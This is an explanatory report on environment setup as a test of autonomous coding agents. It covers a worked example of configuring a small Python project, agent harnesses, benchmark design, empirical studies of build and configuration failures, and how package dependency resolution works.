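# Environment setup and configuration tasks as a test of autonomous coding agents

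## What it takes to get software running on a bare machine

Environment setup means getting a bare or broken machine to run a given program as intended. The environment is everything the program needs besides its own source code: the operating system, libraries, compilers, drivers, settings and services. Programmers do this work when they join a project, replace a computer or move a program to a server. Researchers only recently began to study it as a separate task for AI systems. Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025) knew of only two other works devoted to the task, both from 2024, when they presented *EnvBench*, a benchmark of 994 software projects.

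Most of the work consists of running short commands, but they have to work together, and a project's maintainers seldom write all of them down. Eliseeva and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 68% of developers considered incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and release a significant issue, and 63% complained of inappropriate installation instructions.

### One small project, from start to finish

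The program tidelog, invented for this example, stores tide heights in a database and prints a daily report. Its author wrote it in Python and keeps it in a repository, a folder of source files and their change history. The machine has a fresh copy of Ubuntu 22.04, a common version of Linux, and an internet connection.

The first step is to find out what tidelog needs. The README, the introductory text file in the repository, gives three commands but omits the Python version, which is in a configuration file. A second file lists the packages. The system libraries appear only in the continuous integration (CI) script, which an automated service runs to build and test the project after every change. The prompt of *EnvPilot* (2026), an AI agent for setup, ranks these sources: CI files first, because they often hold the most reliable steps, then dependency files, then the README. *Graph-Guided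 Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that some requirements become apparent only when the program runs, so even a careful reader can miss something.

The next step is to install the system libraries, which are compiled code that many programs on the machine share. Tidelog uses a PostgreSQL database, so it needs libpq, PostgreSQL's client library. Ubuntu's package manager, `apt`, installs libpq and a C compiler with one command.

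The project also needs the right language version. Ubuntu 22.04 comes with Python 3.10 and tidelog needs 3.11, so the newer version has to be installed alongside it, along with a virtual environment, a private folder for this project's packages. A wrong choice of version can go unnoticed until a later step fails. In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced an agent's attempt to set up DataHub, a real project with a web interface. At step seven the agent successfully installed version 17 of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. But Node 17 ships with a newer encryption library that lacks an old hashing method the web interface depended on, and nothing failed until step fourteen.

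With Python in place, `pip install -r requirements.txt` downloads the packages on tidelog's list. Each is a dependency, other people's software that the program needs, usually within a range of versions, and each may have dependencies of its own. Li and colleagues explain that a package manager such as pip can report only that a package was installed correctly, not that its version is right for the project or compatible with packages installed later.

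One item on the list, psycopg2, connects Python to PostgreSQL and includes C code that the machine has to compile. Psycopg's *Installation* page names the prerequisites: a C compiler, the header files of Python and of libpq (short descriptions of what a library offers, which the compiler reads), and a helper program, `pg_config`. If the Python headers are missing, the build stops with `Python.h: No such file or directory`. Even when `pg_config` is installed, it may not be found, because the terminal looks for programs only in the directories listed in a setting called PATH. A ready-compiled package, psycopg2-binary, is easier to install, but the same page advises building from source for production use. Psycopg's developers tell anyone who cannot read a compiler's error message not to try building the next major version.

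Libpq is only the client side. The database server is a service, a separate program that has to be running before tidelog starts. On a full Linux machine, the installer usually starts the server. In the stripped-down systems that most AI agents work in, someone usually has to start it by hand. In either case, someone has to create a user and an empty database.

Tidelog reads the database's location from an environment variable, a named value that the terminal passes to the programs it starts. The command `export DATABASE_URL=postgresql://localhost/tidelog` sets the variable until that terminal session ends. With the variable set, `python -m tidelog report` prints an empty report, the test suite passes, and the setup appears to be done.

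The steps fill in a stack of layers, in which each layer relies on those below it:

| Layer | In the tidelog example | What one sees if it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Application | tidelog's own source code | A wrong result although everything else works |
| Settings | `DATABASE_URL`, PATH | The program looks for the database in the wrong place |
| Services | PostgreSQL server | `Connection refused` |
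| Project packages | psycopg2 and the rest of the list | `ModuleNotFoundError` |
| Language runtime | Python 3.11 | `No matching distribution found` |
| Toolchain | C compiler, header files, `pg_config` | `Python.h: No such file or directory` |
| System libraries | libpq | `cannot open shared object file` |
| Operating system and drivers | Linux; for machine learning, also a graphics card driver | The program finds no graphics card |

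Real projects often have two or three of some layers. Li and colleagues sort setup commands into seven kinds that follow roughly this order, and two exist only for projects that mix languages and so need a second runtime with its own packages. Setting up Tidelog doesn't involve the bottom row, because Ubuntu's standard drivers are enough. Setting up research code often does. *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark built from such code, lists graphics drivers among the dependencies that make setup a bottleneck.

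Many projects are easier to set up than tidelog. Eliseeva and colleagues wrote two fixed scripts, without AI, that read a project's configuration files and install the language version and packages named there. The scripts set up 62 of 391 Python projects (15.9%) and 309 of 977 Java and Kotlin projects (31.6%). Python projects faced a lenient test, since they passed if a static check found no missing packages, without the program being run. But the sample excluded projects that ship with their own container files, some of which would presumably have been easy.

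### The agent and its harness

A language model can attempt all of this because the work consists of typing commands and reading their output. A coding agent is a model in a loop. The model receives the task and writes a command, software runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next command based on that output. If pip stops because `libpq-fe.h` is missing, a competent model installs the libpq headers and then runs pip again.

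The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop by querying the model, executing the commands it returns and ending the run. A harness can be very small. The core of mini-swe-agent, which many published evaluations use, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only one tool, the Linux command line.

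Small design choices in a harness matter a good deal for setup. Mini-swe-agent runs every command in a fresh process, so files persist from one command to the next and terminal settings do not. An agent that types the `export` line above and then starts tidelog in a second command will find the variable gone. It has to put both on one line or write the value to a file. A harness that keeps one terminal session open spares the model this problem. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws the general conclusion that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating harness and model together. (SWE-bench and others also use "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out tasks and grades them, which is a different thing.)

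### When an environment counts as valid

Tidelog printed its report once, in one terminal, which is weak evidence that the setup works. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which presents a setup agent with its own method of checking, defines the goal more strictly, in terms of container images. An image is a packaged file system that holds a program and its environment. It can be used to start any number of isolated copies, called containers. Docker, the usual tool, builds an image from a text file of commands called a Dockerfile.

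Let R be a repository at a fixed revision, and F the set of things that the repository declares a user can run, such as the test suite and the documented commands. Let D be the set of reproducible container images and C the set of failures that setup causes. An environment E is then valid under this condition:

Valid(E, R) ⇔ E ∈ D, and Run(f, E) ∉ C for every f ∈ F

An environment is valid if it exists as an image that others can start and nothing the project documents fails in it because of the setup. Zhou and colleagues group the failures in C into four kinds: incompatible dependencies, a missing toolchain, broken or partly installed packages, and a way of checking that does not suit the project. C excludes bugs in the source code, faulty tests and unsupported features. The environment is therefore still valid if a test fails because tidelog rounds a tide height wrongly, but not if the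 same test fails because Python cannot load libpq.

The first condition exposes mistakes that go unnoticed in a live terminal. An image stores files, but not running programs or the variables of a terminal session. A container started from a snapshot of the tidelog machine would therefore have no database server running and no `DATABASE_URL`, so the report command would fail there even though it had just worked on the original machine.

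"Reproducible" is a weaker requirement here than it sounds, though, because Zhou and colleagues accept an image saved from a hand-configured container, which can be copied indefinitely even if nobody knows how to rebuild it. Li and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the agent's output rebuild the setup in a fresh environment without the original container. The second condition also has a weakness. F contains only what the project declares, so a project with two documented commands is easier to satisfy than one with forty, however complex the projects really are. Still, the definition is stricter than the usual practice of running only the test suite, which leaves the documented commands unchecked.

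### Why coding benchmarks skip this work

SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents, begins where the tidelog example ended. It consists of 2,294 reported problems from 12 Python repositories, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human annotators reviewed. The agent gets the repository and the problem report and must change the source code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists the grading steps in order: prepare the images, apply the agent's patch, run the tests, and determine the result.

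Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark on many models, published the scripts that build one of these images, for a problem in the web framework Django. The bottom stage installs Ubuntu 22.04, a long list of system packages and a tool for managing Python versions. The middle stage adds Python 3.6 and Django's dependencies. The top stage copies in the exact revision of Django that the problem uses and installs it. For the plotting library matplotlib, the scripts also install image and video tools and much of the LaTeX typesetting system.

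The people who did that work had trouble with it. Epoch AI could not build four of the 2,294 images. Most of the Dockerfiles do not fix the versions of their dependencies, so an image built this year may differ from one built last year. The engineer on the project also lost a day to pip's download cache. The documented way to turn it off was to set a variable to 1, but that crashed the old versions of pip that the oldest problems use. Setting it to 0 worked for all of them. An agent that takes SWE-bench faces very little of this. Evaluators have also dropped tasks because their environments did not work properly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, its own runs exclude 16 of the 500 tasks for reasons such as incompatible dependencies, while OpenAI reported GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. For later releases, Anthropic repaired the tasks and used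 all 500.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to write whole projects, uses prepared images to separate the quality of the code from variation in the environment. Similarly, a code-repair benchmark would be a poor one if half its failures came from a missing header file. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) packs each repository and all its dependencies into an image so that tests need no downloads, and *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, also prepares the environment and the test script in advance. Agents now do some of this preparation in bulk, as in *SWE-rebench V2*, which used mini-swe-agent with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. But a benchmark builder can leave out a repository that is hard to set up, which a user who needs that particular program cannot do.

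A high score on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle setup. Claude Opus 5 with mini-swe-agent had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified by 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it is saturated. The score does show fluency with the command line, which setup also needs, but not whether the agent could have set up the machine it was working on. Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) complained in *SetupBench* that existing benchmarks tested agents almost exclusively in "pre-baked environments", and wrote 93 tasks that start from a bare Linux system.

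That gap interests people who forecast how much AI systems will do unsupervised. Many such forecasts are based on the length of task that a model can complete, and that length means something different if a person first spent an hour setting up compilers and databases, because the agent did not work alone. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Human programmers often work on machines that a colleague configured, and a company can prepare one image and start a thousand agents from it, so the human share of the work may be small. That share is largest when the agent meets something new, such as an unfamiliar repository or a server that stopped working overnight.

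## How often builds and configurations break, and why

People often fail at this work too. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who logged or ran large numbers of builds. A build is one run of a build system, the tool and scripts that turn source code into a runnable program. Reported failure rates range from a few percent to more than 70%. Much of that variation depends on whether developers are building a project they work on every day, on a machine already set up for it, or someone else's project, which may not work with the software versions they have installed.

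### Developers building their own projects

The largest study, *Programmers' Build Errors* (Seo, Sadowski and colleagues, 2014), analysed 26.6 million builds that thousands of developers at Google ran over nine months. *Oops, My Tests Broke the Build* (Beller, Gousios and Zaidman, 2017) reviews the Google research and reports that missing dependencies were the most important reason for builds to break. Google runs a central build system for its developers, so few of these failures can have come from a badly prepared machine. More often, presumably, a programmer had used a library but not yet listed it in the build files.

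In later figures for Java at Google, one compiler error, the unresolved symbol, accounted for 47% of the time developers spent on broken builds. The compiler reports this error when it cannot find a name used in the code. The cause can be a missing library, the wrong version of a library or a spelling mistake, and the message looks much the same in each case. In the same figures, 26% of builds started from the command line failed, compared with 3% of those started from an IDE, a program for writing code that marks many errors as the programmer types.

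*Revisiting "Programmers' Build Errors" in the Visual Studio Context* (Rabbani, Harvey et al., 2018) repeated the Google study using 13,300 build events from Visual Studio. About 13% of those builds failed, according to the review of earlier work in Sulír et al. (2024). The developers were mostly building their own code.

Results from continuous integration differ because the service starts each job on a fresh machine and also runs the tests. Beller and colleagues analysed 2,640,825 Java and Ruby builds on Travis CI, then a popular service for open-source projects, and found that failing tests were the most important single reason for broken builds. A Travis job first installs packages, and if that goes wrong, the service stops the job and marks it "errored". If the job breaks later, during compiling or testing, the service marks it "failed". Tests can be the main cause of broken builds only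 if most jobs get past installation. That is to be expected, since the maintainers have written the setup down in a file for the service and every earlier run has tested it.

Counts of CI failures can overstate the number of separate faults, though, because a fault left unrepaired for a week can be counted many times. In 2017, Rausch and colleagues studied the Travis CI logs of 14 open-source Java projects. They found that a significant fraction of the errors were tests that failed because an earlier build had failed, according to the summary in *Revisiting the building of past snapshots* (Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and colleagues, 2022).

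The choice of denominator matters just as much. *PhantomRun* (2026) covers embedded software, which runs on devices such as sensors and controllers. On average, only 10% of all CI failures in its projects happened at the build stage. Dependencies accounted for 71.5% of the compilation errors at that stage (61.2% were hardware dependencies), syntax errors for 15.6%, and compiler settings for 3.2%. Multiplying 10% by 71.5% puts dependency errors at roughly 7% of all CI failures, so dependencies are the main cause of compilation errors in these projects but a minor cause of CI failures overall.

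### Building someone else's project

In *A Quantitative Study of Java Software Buildability*, Sulír and Porubän (2016) simulated a programmer who downloads a project and runs the standard build command without reading any instructions. This is closer to the situation of an agent that has to set up an unfamiliar repository. They drew 10,000 random Java projects from GitHub, of which 7,264 had a build file for Maven, Gradle or Ant in their top folder. A script tried to build each of these once, in a container with Java 8 and all three tools, with the tests switched off where possible and a one-hour limit.

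The build failed in 38% of cases. Judging by the error logs, dependencies caused 39% of the failures and Java compilation caused 22%. Another 6% occurred during documentation generation, which isn't needed to run the program. Missing or invalid configuration properties accounted for just under 5%.

Projects that failed to build were larger than those that built, with a median of 101 files against 70, and had gone longer without an update, with a median of 312 days against 174. Popularity made no significant difference, at least among these mostly obscure projects. A 2017 study by Hassan and colleagues, as summarised by Maes-Bermejo and colleagues, also found build failures in 86 of the 200 most popular Java projects on GitHub and showed that a program could resolve 52 of them automatically.

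Sulír and Porubän also tried to repair a few failures by hand, following the README where there was one. The first project, updated less than a year earlier, still failed after they followed its instructions. It built only when they replaced Gradle 2.14 with Gradle 2.10. The second needed a file from a sister project, which had to be downloaded and built separately.

Four years later the same experiment went worse. Sulír, Bačíková and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Dataset of Local Java Software Build Results*, drew a new sample, moved to the current versions of all the tools, and found that 59% of 7,233 projects failed. Compilation errors had overtaken dependencies as the largest group, at 36% against 27%. The category "wrong JDK version" stayed at about 1% in both years. (The JDK, or Java Development Kit, contains the Java compiler and standard libraries.)

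That 1% is misleading, because a build fell into the category only if the build tool explicitly reported the Java version as the problem. The experiment had moved from Java 8 to Java 11, which no longer includes an XML library that many older programs use. A program that needs it fails on Java 11 with an error about a missing package. This counts as a compilation error in the statistics and looks like a missing dependency to a programmer, but an older JDK fixes it. After reading a few logs, Sulír and colleagues suspected that such incompatible changes caused some of the new failures, and left it to others to measure how many.

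Sulír, Porubän and Chodarev (2026), in *Local Software Buildability across Java Versions*, tried to build 2,500 Java projects on each Java version from 6 to 23. From Java 8 onward, between 30% and 44% of the projects built, with the peak at Java 17, whereas they had expected success to fall steadily as the versions went up. Switching to an older version repaired 52% of the builds that failed on the newest. About 32% of the projects failed on every version, so the Java version alone cannot explain those failures. Together, the last two figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the projects fail on the newest version.

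The repair is also easy to automate. Trying the four Java versions with long-term support (8, 11, 17 and 21) was particularly effective, and a script can do that without interpreting error messages. The failure rates therefore make the work look somewhat harder than it is. A person who reads the project's configuration file would often pick the right version at the first attempt. The 2020 experiment also ignored the script that many Gradle projects include to fetch the right version of Gradle, because a very large share of these scripts did not work with Java 11.

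### How a working build decays

If a project fails to build today, its developers may have published it broken, or something outside it may have changed since. In *There and Back Again* (2017), Tufano, Palomba and colleagues tried to compile every snapshot (the state of the code after one recorded change) of 100 Apache Software Foundation Java projects that used Maven. They downloaded the snapshots in September 2014 and reported 219,395 of them, but Maes-Bermejo and colleagues later noticed that the published list contains 174,505. The job took eleven weeks on three servers.

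On average, 38% of a project's history compiled, and the median was just under 30%. Of the errors, 58% occurred while Maven was resolving dependencies, which mostly means finding and downloading them. Errors in the build file itself made up 10% and compilation errors 4%. In 18 projects nothing compiled, because they were parts of larger projects and needed the parent project's build, which the experiment did not provide. Excluding them raises the average to about 46%.

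Older snapshots compile less often, but the effect of age may be smaller than the medians suggest. In the median project, 47% of the newest quarter of snapshots compiled, against 12% of the oldest quarter, a fourfold difference that Tufano and colleagues emphasise. The averages are much closer, at 44% and 36%. The share of old snapshots that compile ranges from almost none in some projects to nearly all in others. All 1,759 snapshots of one project compiled, and that project had only ever depended on two libraries, always using major releases.

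Code that fails to build now may have built when the developers were working on it. Apache Oltu could not download one of its libraries for 193 changes in a row, until someone corrected the reference in the build file. The reference may have been wrong from the start, or it may have worked at the time and failed only after the library moved. Tufano and colleagues could not tell which, because nobody recorded whether the old address worked at the time.

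Maes-Bermejo and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the experiment on the same snapshots in 2020. They recovered every snapshot for 79 of the 100 projects. In those projects, the average share of snapshots that compiled had fallen from 37% to 25%, and the median from 29% to 9%. Of the 22,737 snapshots that had compiled in the first study, 8,257 no longer did, although their source code had not changed. In 59% of these new failures, Maven could not obtain something it needed, and none of them was an error in compiling the code. Another 184 snapshots that had failed in the first study now compiled, usually because a file that was unavailable in 2014 was back online.

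This is the clearest evidence of decay in the literature, though some of the difference may come from the scripts used. Tufano and colleagues had not published theirs, so Maes-Bermejo and colleagues wrote their own. They also tested 80 larger, more active projects from outside Apache and found that, on average, 42% of a project's history compiled.

Research code decays in similar ways, and much of it starts out in worse condition. For *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks, which are documents that mix code with text and results. Only 24% of those they tried to run finished without an error, and 4% reproduced the results stored in the notebook. For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Trisovic, Lau and colleagues ran more than 9,000 R files that researchers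 had deposited in Harvard's Dataverse archive. On the first attempt, 74% failed, and 56% still failed after an automatic clean-up of common mistakes. According to Sulír et al., Horton and Parnin tested short code snippets shared on GitHub as "Gists", which seldom come with a proper list of dependencies, and less than a quarter ran without changes.

Writing the environment down as a Dockerfile doesn't ensure that it will build. *Shipwright* (Henkel, Silva and colleagues, 2021) found that more than a quarter of the Dockerfiles it examined on GitHub failed to build. Many Dockerfiles, like those for SWE-bench, download whatever versions are current at the time of the build.

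Benchmark builders now run into the same decay when they prepare tasks for AI agents. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, used an agent to rebuild the environments of old Python projects, and they mention unavailable packages, outdated interfaces and system libraries that no dependency file lists. About 1,000 of about 7,000 candidate tasks on updating a project to a new library version passed their filter. The filter also removed tasks whose test results were inconsistent over five runs or did not change as expected with the known fix, so an unknown share of the removals was unrelated to setup.

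### Wrong settings in programs that already run

Configuration accounts for only 5% or 6% of failures in the build studies. A build needs few settings, while a database or web server has hundreds, most of which take effect only once the program is running.

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) is the standard study of such errors. It covers 546 real cases, 309 from customers of a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source systems (CentOS Linux, the MySQL database, the Apache web server and the OpenLDAP directory server). In each system, between 70% and 86% of the errors were mistakes in setting a parameter. The rest came from incompatible software versions or from the way components were put together.

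Between 38% and 54% of the parameter mistakes broke rules about format or permitted values, which an automatic checker could catch. Most of the others were values that the program accepts but that are wrong for the purpose. In the tidelog example from the previous section, a `DATABASE_URL` with a missing slash would break a format rule, while the address of last year's database would be accepted but wrong. Between 12% and 30% of the parameter mistakes were conflicts between settings that might each be fine alone. In 22% to 57% of all cases, the problem involved a setting outside the affected system, sometimes on another machine. Only 7% to 16% of all cases produced a message that pointed to the actual error.

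Software makers share the blame for configuration problems because they offer many settings that few users change, and each one is another place to look when something goes wrong. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) compared the settings that programs offer with those that people change in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*. In each system they studied, at most 17% of the parameters were set by a majority of users, and in one system users hardly ever changed 54% of them.

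Configuration errors also cause outages at companies with professional operators. For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used news stories and public incident reports to study 597 outages at 32 internet services. Configuration caused about 10% of the outages with a known cause, compared with 16% for software upgrades. Another 8% or so began in a different service that the failed one depended on. For more than half of the outages, nobody had published a cause.

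### The recorded causes side by side

The table gives the share each study reports for each cause. The percentages in a row have different denominators, so they cannot be averaged.

| Cause | Builds | Running systems |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incompatible dependency | Tufano and colleagues: 58% of errors in old snapshots. Maes-Bermejo and colleagues: 63% for 79 of the same projects in 2020. Sulír and colleagues: 39% of failed builds in 2016, 27% in 2020. *PhantomRun*: 71.5% of compilation errors, mostly hardware | Yin and colleagues: part of the 14% to 30% of errors that are not parameter mistakes |
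| Toolchain (compilers and related tools) | Sulír and colleagues, 2020: 1%, going by error messages. Sulír and colleagues, 2026: 52% of failures on the newest Java disappear with an older one. *PhantomRun*: 3.2%, compiler settings only | No separate figure |
| Wrong parameter | Sulír and colleagues: 5% in 2016, 6% in 2020 | Yin and colleagues: 70% to 86% of configuration errors. Gunawi and colleagues: 10% of outages, for configuration of any kind |
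| Interaction between components | No separate figure | Yin and colleagues: 12% to 30% of parameter mistakes are conflicts between settings; 22% to 57% of all cases involve a setting outside the system |
| External service | Counted under dependencies when a download fails | Gunawi and colleagues: 8% of outages |
| Test failure | Beller and colleagues: the largest single cause on Travis CI. Left out of the other build studies | Does not apply |

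Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies classify failures. Tufano and colleagues put compilation errors at 4%, and Sulír and colleagues at 23% to 36%. Maes-Bermejo and colleagues report no compilation errors among the 110,753 failed Maven builds in their second sample, which is hard to believe. Following Tufano and colleagues, they classified each failure by the name of the exception that Maven raised, and put 12,426 failures with a very general exception under "other". Sulír and Porubän found the same exception, checked which part of Maven had raised it, and traced it to the compiler in 18% of all failed Maven builds. Compilation errors are therefore probably much more common than the two history studies suggest, which weakens their conclusion that developers rarely commit code that does not compile.

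A build also stops at its first serious error. In the 2020 repeat, the number of compilation errors fell from 2,807 to 2,544 although the code had not improved. Some of those snapshots now failed at the download, before reaching the compiler. The shares of failures attributed to dependencies therefore count only the first obstacle in each build. Fixing a missing library may reveal a second fault, and no study in the table counts how many faults must be fixed before a typical project builds.

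The samples also have gaps. Logs of old snapshots and CI runs contain only what developers committed or submitted, so they miss failures that were fixed before then. The Google and Visual Studio studies capture those failures, but only on machines that were already set up. Yin and colleagues studied problems that users had reported, which leaves out errors that people solved on their own or never noticed.

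Nearly all the build figures are about Java, which is the most serious gap for the purposes of this report. Sulír and Porubän also excluded Android apps and projects that call code in other languages, because these need additional toolchains. That leaves out much of what makes setup hard in Python, where packages often contain C code that has to match the machine. *PhantomRun* suggests how much difficulty hardware can add.

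### Common, slow and silent faults

Missing and incompatible dependencies are the most common faults in any sample of old projects or projects written by strangers. Wrong toolchain versions are probably almost as common, but they are recorded under other names. Many of these faults are easy to fix once someone finds the right version, which is why a script that tries four Java versions repairs so many builds. It is harder to choose versions for dozens of packages that constrain each other, which the next section covers. A file that is no longer available online is harder still to deal with, because changing versions doesn't restore it.

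There is less evidence on which faults are slow to diagnose, because few of these studies timed anyone. The Google figure of 47% for unresolved symbols mixes frequency with difficulty, since the message may take up so much time because it appears so often. The best indirect evidence is that few configuration errors produce a message that points to the cause. Conflicts between settings, and faults in settings on another machine, probably take longest to diagnose, because the part that fails is not the part that needs changing. These faults are rare in build logs, so a test that drew its tasks only from build logs would contain few of them.

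Silent faults are the hardest to count, because studies that start from failed builds miss them. Gallaba, Macho and colleagues (2018), in *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data*, looked at 3.7 million build jobs from 1,276 open-source projects and found that 12% of the passing builds contained a failure that the project had set the build service to ignore. Many of these failures are harmless and ignored on purpose, for instance when a project tests a future version of its language that it does not yet expect to work. But anyone who checks only the final status will not learn that part of the build failed.

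The notebook study suggests that silent faults may be much more frequent in research code. Of the notebooks that ran to the end, only about one in six reproduced its stored results. Some of the rest probably differed only in a printed date or a random number, and others in the result itself, perhaps because a newer library computes something differently. A person can't distinguish these cases from the exit code, or from the output without having seen the correct version.

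## Choosing compatible package versions

Dependency resolution means choosing a version of each package that a program needs, directly or through other packages, so that the versions satisfy every version range at once. Package managers such as pip do this automatically, and do it well when the project's files list every requirement correctly. Working out the requirements that those files leave out is harder for both people and agents.

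### How a resolver works

A version range is a condition on version numbers. The range `>=1.2` allows version 1.2 and anything later, `<2` rules out version 2 and above, and `==1.5.3` allows only that release. Many projects follow semantic versioning, a convention under which only a change in the first number may break programs that use the package. In a JavaScript or Rust project, `^1.2.3` therefore means 1.2.3 or later, but below 2.0.0.

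The packages a project names are its direct dependencies, and the other packages those need in turn are its transitive dependencies. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, give the example of a project that lists only pandas, a library for tables of data. When pip installs pandas, it also fetches numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six.

Gibb, Ferris and colleagues (2026), in *Package Managers à la Carte*, surveyed more than thirty package managers and reduced their shared problem to three conditions. Let S be the chosen set of packages, each a name with a version. S is a valid resolution if:

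- S contains the project itself;
- for every dependency of every package in S, S also contains a version within the required range;
- S contains at most one version of any name.

Suppose tidelog, the tide-recording program from the first section, gains charts and forecasts. It now needs two packages, plotter and harmonics, and both use a third, arrays. All three packages are invented for this example.

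| Package | Requires |
|---|---|
| tidelog | plotter (any version), harmonics (any version) |
| plotter 1 | arrays (any version) |
| plotter 2 | arrays `>=2` |
| harmonics 1 | arrays `<2` |
| arrays 1, arrays 2 | nothing |

A resolver that tries newer releases first starts with plotter 2, which needs arrays 2. Harmonics rules out arrays 2, so the resolver backtracks, which means it undoes its earlier choice, tries plotter 1 and finishes with arrays 1.

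A SAT solver can do the same job. This is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses. *Solving package dependencies* (2008) describes the translation, in which a variable is true if the package is installed and each dependency becomes an implication. With one variable per version (T for tidelog, P1 and P2 for plotter, H1 for harmonics, A1 and A2 for arrays), the example has eight clauses:

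| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Install tidelog |
| not T, or P1, or P2 | tidelog needs some version of plotter |
| not T, or H1 | tidelog needs harmonics |
| not P1, or A1, or A2 | plotter 1 needs some version of arrays |
| not P2, or A2 | plotter 2 needs arrays 2 |
| not H1, or A1 | harmonics needs arrays 1 |
| not P1, or not P2 | Only one version of plotter |
| not A1, or not A2 | Only one version of arrays |

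Tidelog must be installed, and it requires harmonics 1, which requires arrays 1. Only one version of arrays can be installed, so arrays 2 is ruled out, and so is plotter 2, which depends on it. Tidelog must therefore use plotter 1. The only solution is tidelog with plotter 1, harmonics 1 and arrays 1.

Now suppose tidelog's author starts using a feature that only plotter 2 has, and raises the requirement to `plotter>=2`. This adds the clause "not T, or P2". P2 now has to be true, which makes A2 true, but harmonics has already made A2 false. No set of versions works, so the resolver stops with an error.

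The version ranges alone don't show how to resolve the conflict. The `<2` limit in harmonics may reflect a real incompatibility with arrays 2, or the package's author may have added it as a precaution before arrays 2 existed. Gibb and colleagues point out that a package's author chooses its version numbers, but whether a change breaks another program depends on how that program uses the package.

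Some package managers avoid such conflicts by relaxing the conditions. With npm, the package manager for JavaScript, plotter and harmonics can each have their own copy of arrays. Cargo, for Rust, allows this only if the two versions differ in their first number. Go's package manager lets packages specify only minimum versions and picks the highest of them, leaving package authors to fix any incompatibility. Maven, for Java, uses the version nearest to the project in the chain of dependencies without solving the constraints, so a program can install without errors but fail when it runs.

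### Why the problem is hard in theory and usually quick in practice

The example needed no guessing because each clause fixed the next value. In general, a solver has to guess a value, follow the consequences and backtrack if they conflict. According to *Dependency Solving Is Still Hard, but We Are Getting Better at It* (2020), researchers first showed in 2006 that the problem is NP-complete for Debian Linux packages. A proposed solution is therefore quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

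Gibb and colleagues prove the same result using only their three conditions. They start from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem whose clauses have three parts, such as "x, or not y, or z". Each variable becomes a package with two versions, "true" and "false". Each clause becomes a three-version package that the project requires. For the clause above, one version depends on x "true", one on y "false" and one on z "true". A valid set can contain only one version of x, so x cannot be both true and false. The packages therefore have a valid resolution exactly when the formula has a solution, so a resolver that was quick on every input could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

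Choosing versions is rarely that hard in real projects. It is hard only when packages set upper limits on their dependencies' versions and only one version of each package can be installed. Gibb and colleagues show that if either condition is missing, a single pass through the dependencies is enough. If most packages in a project set only lower limits, the newest release of everything will usually satisfy them, which is presumably why most installations finish without much searching. When limits clash, modern solvers record why a combination failed and skip others that would fail for the same reason.

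### Lock files and the fhempy case

A resolver can select different versions next month because new releases keep appearing. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package the resolver selected, including transitive dependencies. Poetry, a Python package manager, records these versions in `poetry.lock`, and anyone who later runs `poetry install` gets the recorded versions.

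An agent can lose the protection of locked versions by switching tools. Zhou and colleagues describe this happening when Repo2Run, an agent that sets up Python projects, tried to set up fhempy, a Python extension for smart-home software. The command `poetry install` failed because the locked dependencies conflicted. The agent repeated similar commands without working out the cause, then switched to `pip install`. The installed versions no longer matched the locked ones, and a series of dependency errors followed.

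Pip ignores `poetry.lock` and normally picks the newest releases allowed by the version ranges in the project's configuration file, which the developers may never have tested together. Installing packages one at a time makes this worse, because pip may replace a package to satisfy the latest request and then warn that an earlier package's requirements are no longer met. An agent that responds to each warning with another `pip install` can repeat this cycle for a long time.

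SetupX, the agent that Zhou and colleagues built, stores advice from earlier setups. Its entry for Poetry projects with a lock file is to avoid pip, inspect the configuration and lock files, and resolve the conflict inside Poetry. In the version they print, the entry had come up 63 times, and an AI judge had counted 37 successes and 15 failures. The lock file itself can be at fault, for instance if it requires a release that does not support the machine's Python version. The usual remedy then is `poetry lock`, which works out a new set of compatible versions. Fhempy is also a single case, which Zhou and colleagues chose to show a weakness in a competing agent, so it doesn't indicate how often agents make this mistake.

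### What a resolver cannot see

A resolver works only from declared requirements, so it can miss packages that the code uses but the project doesn't list. In *DI-BENCH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models fill such gaps. They removed the dependency lists from 581 working repositories in four languages, asked models to rewrite them from the source code, and ran each project's own tests. The best model succeeded on 48% of the Python projects. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation and had to answer without running anything.

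One example uses `SCORERS`, a part of the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The project required scikit-learn 1.1.0, but the model wrote `>=1.2.2`. A dependency resolver would have accepted either requirement, but the test failed because the installed release no longer had `SCORERS`.

Even the name of a package can be hard to infer, because the name in the code may differ from the name to install. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of `import cv2`, which needs the package opencv-python. Likewise, `import docx` can mean the package python-docx, but a different package called docx also exists. Pan and colleagues show Repo2Run installing the wrong one for the Wegent project, although the agent had already seen the right name in the project's files.

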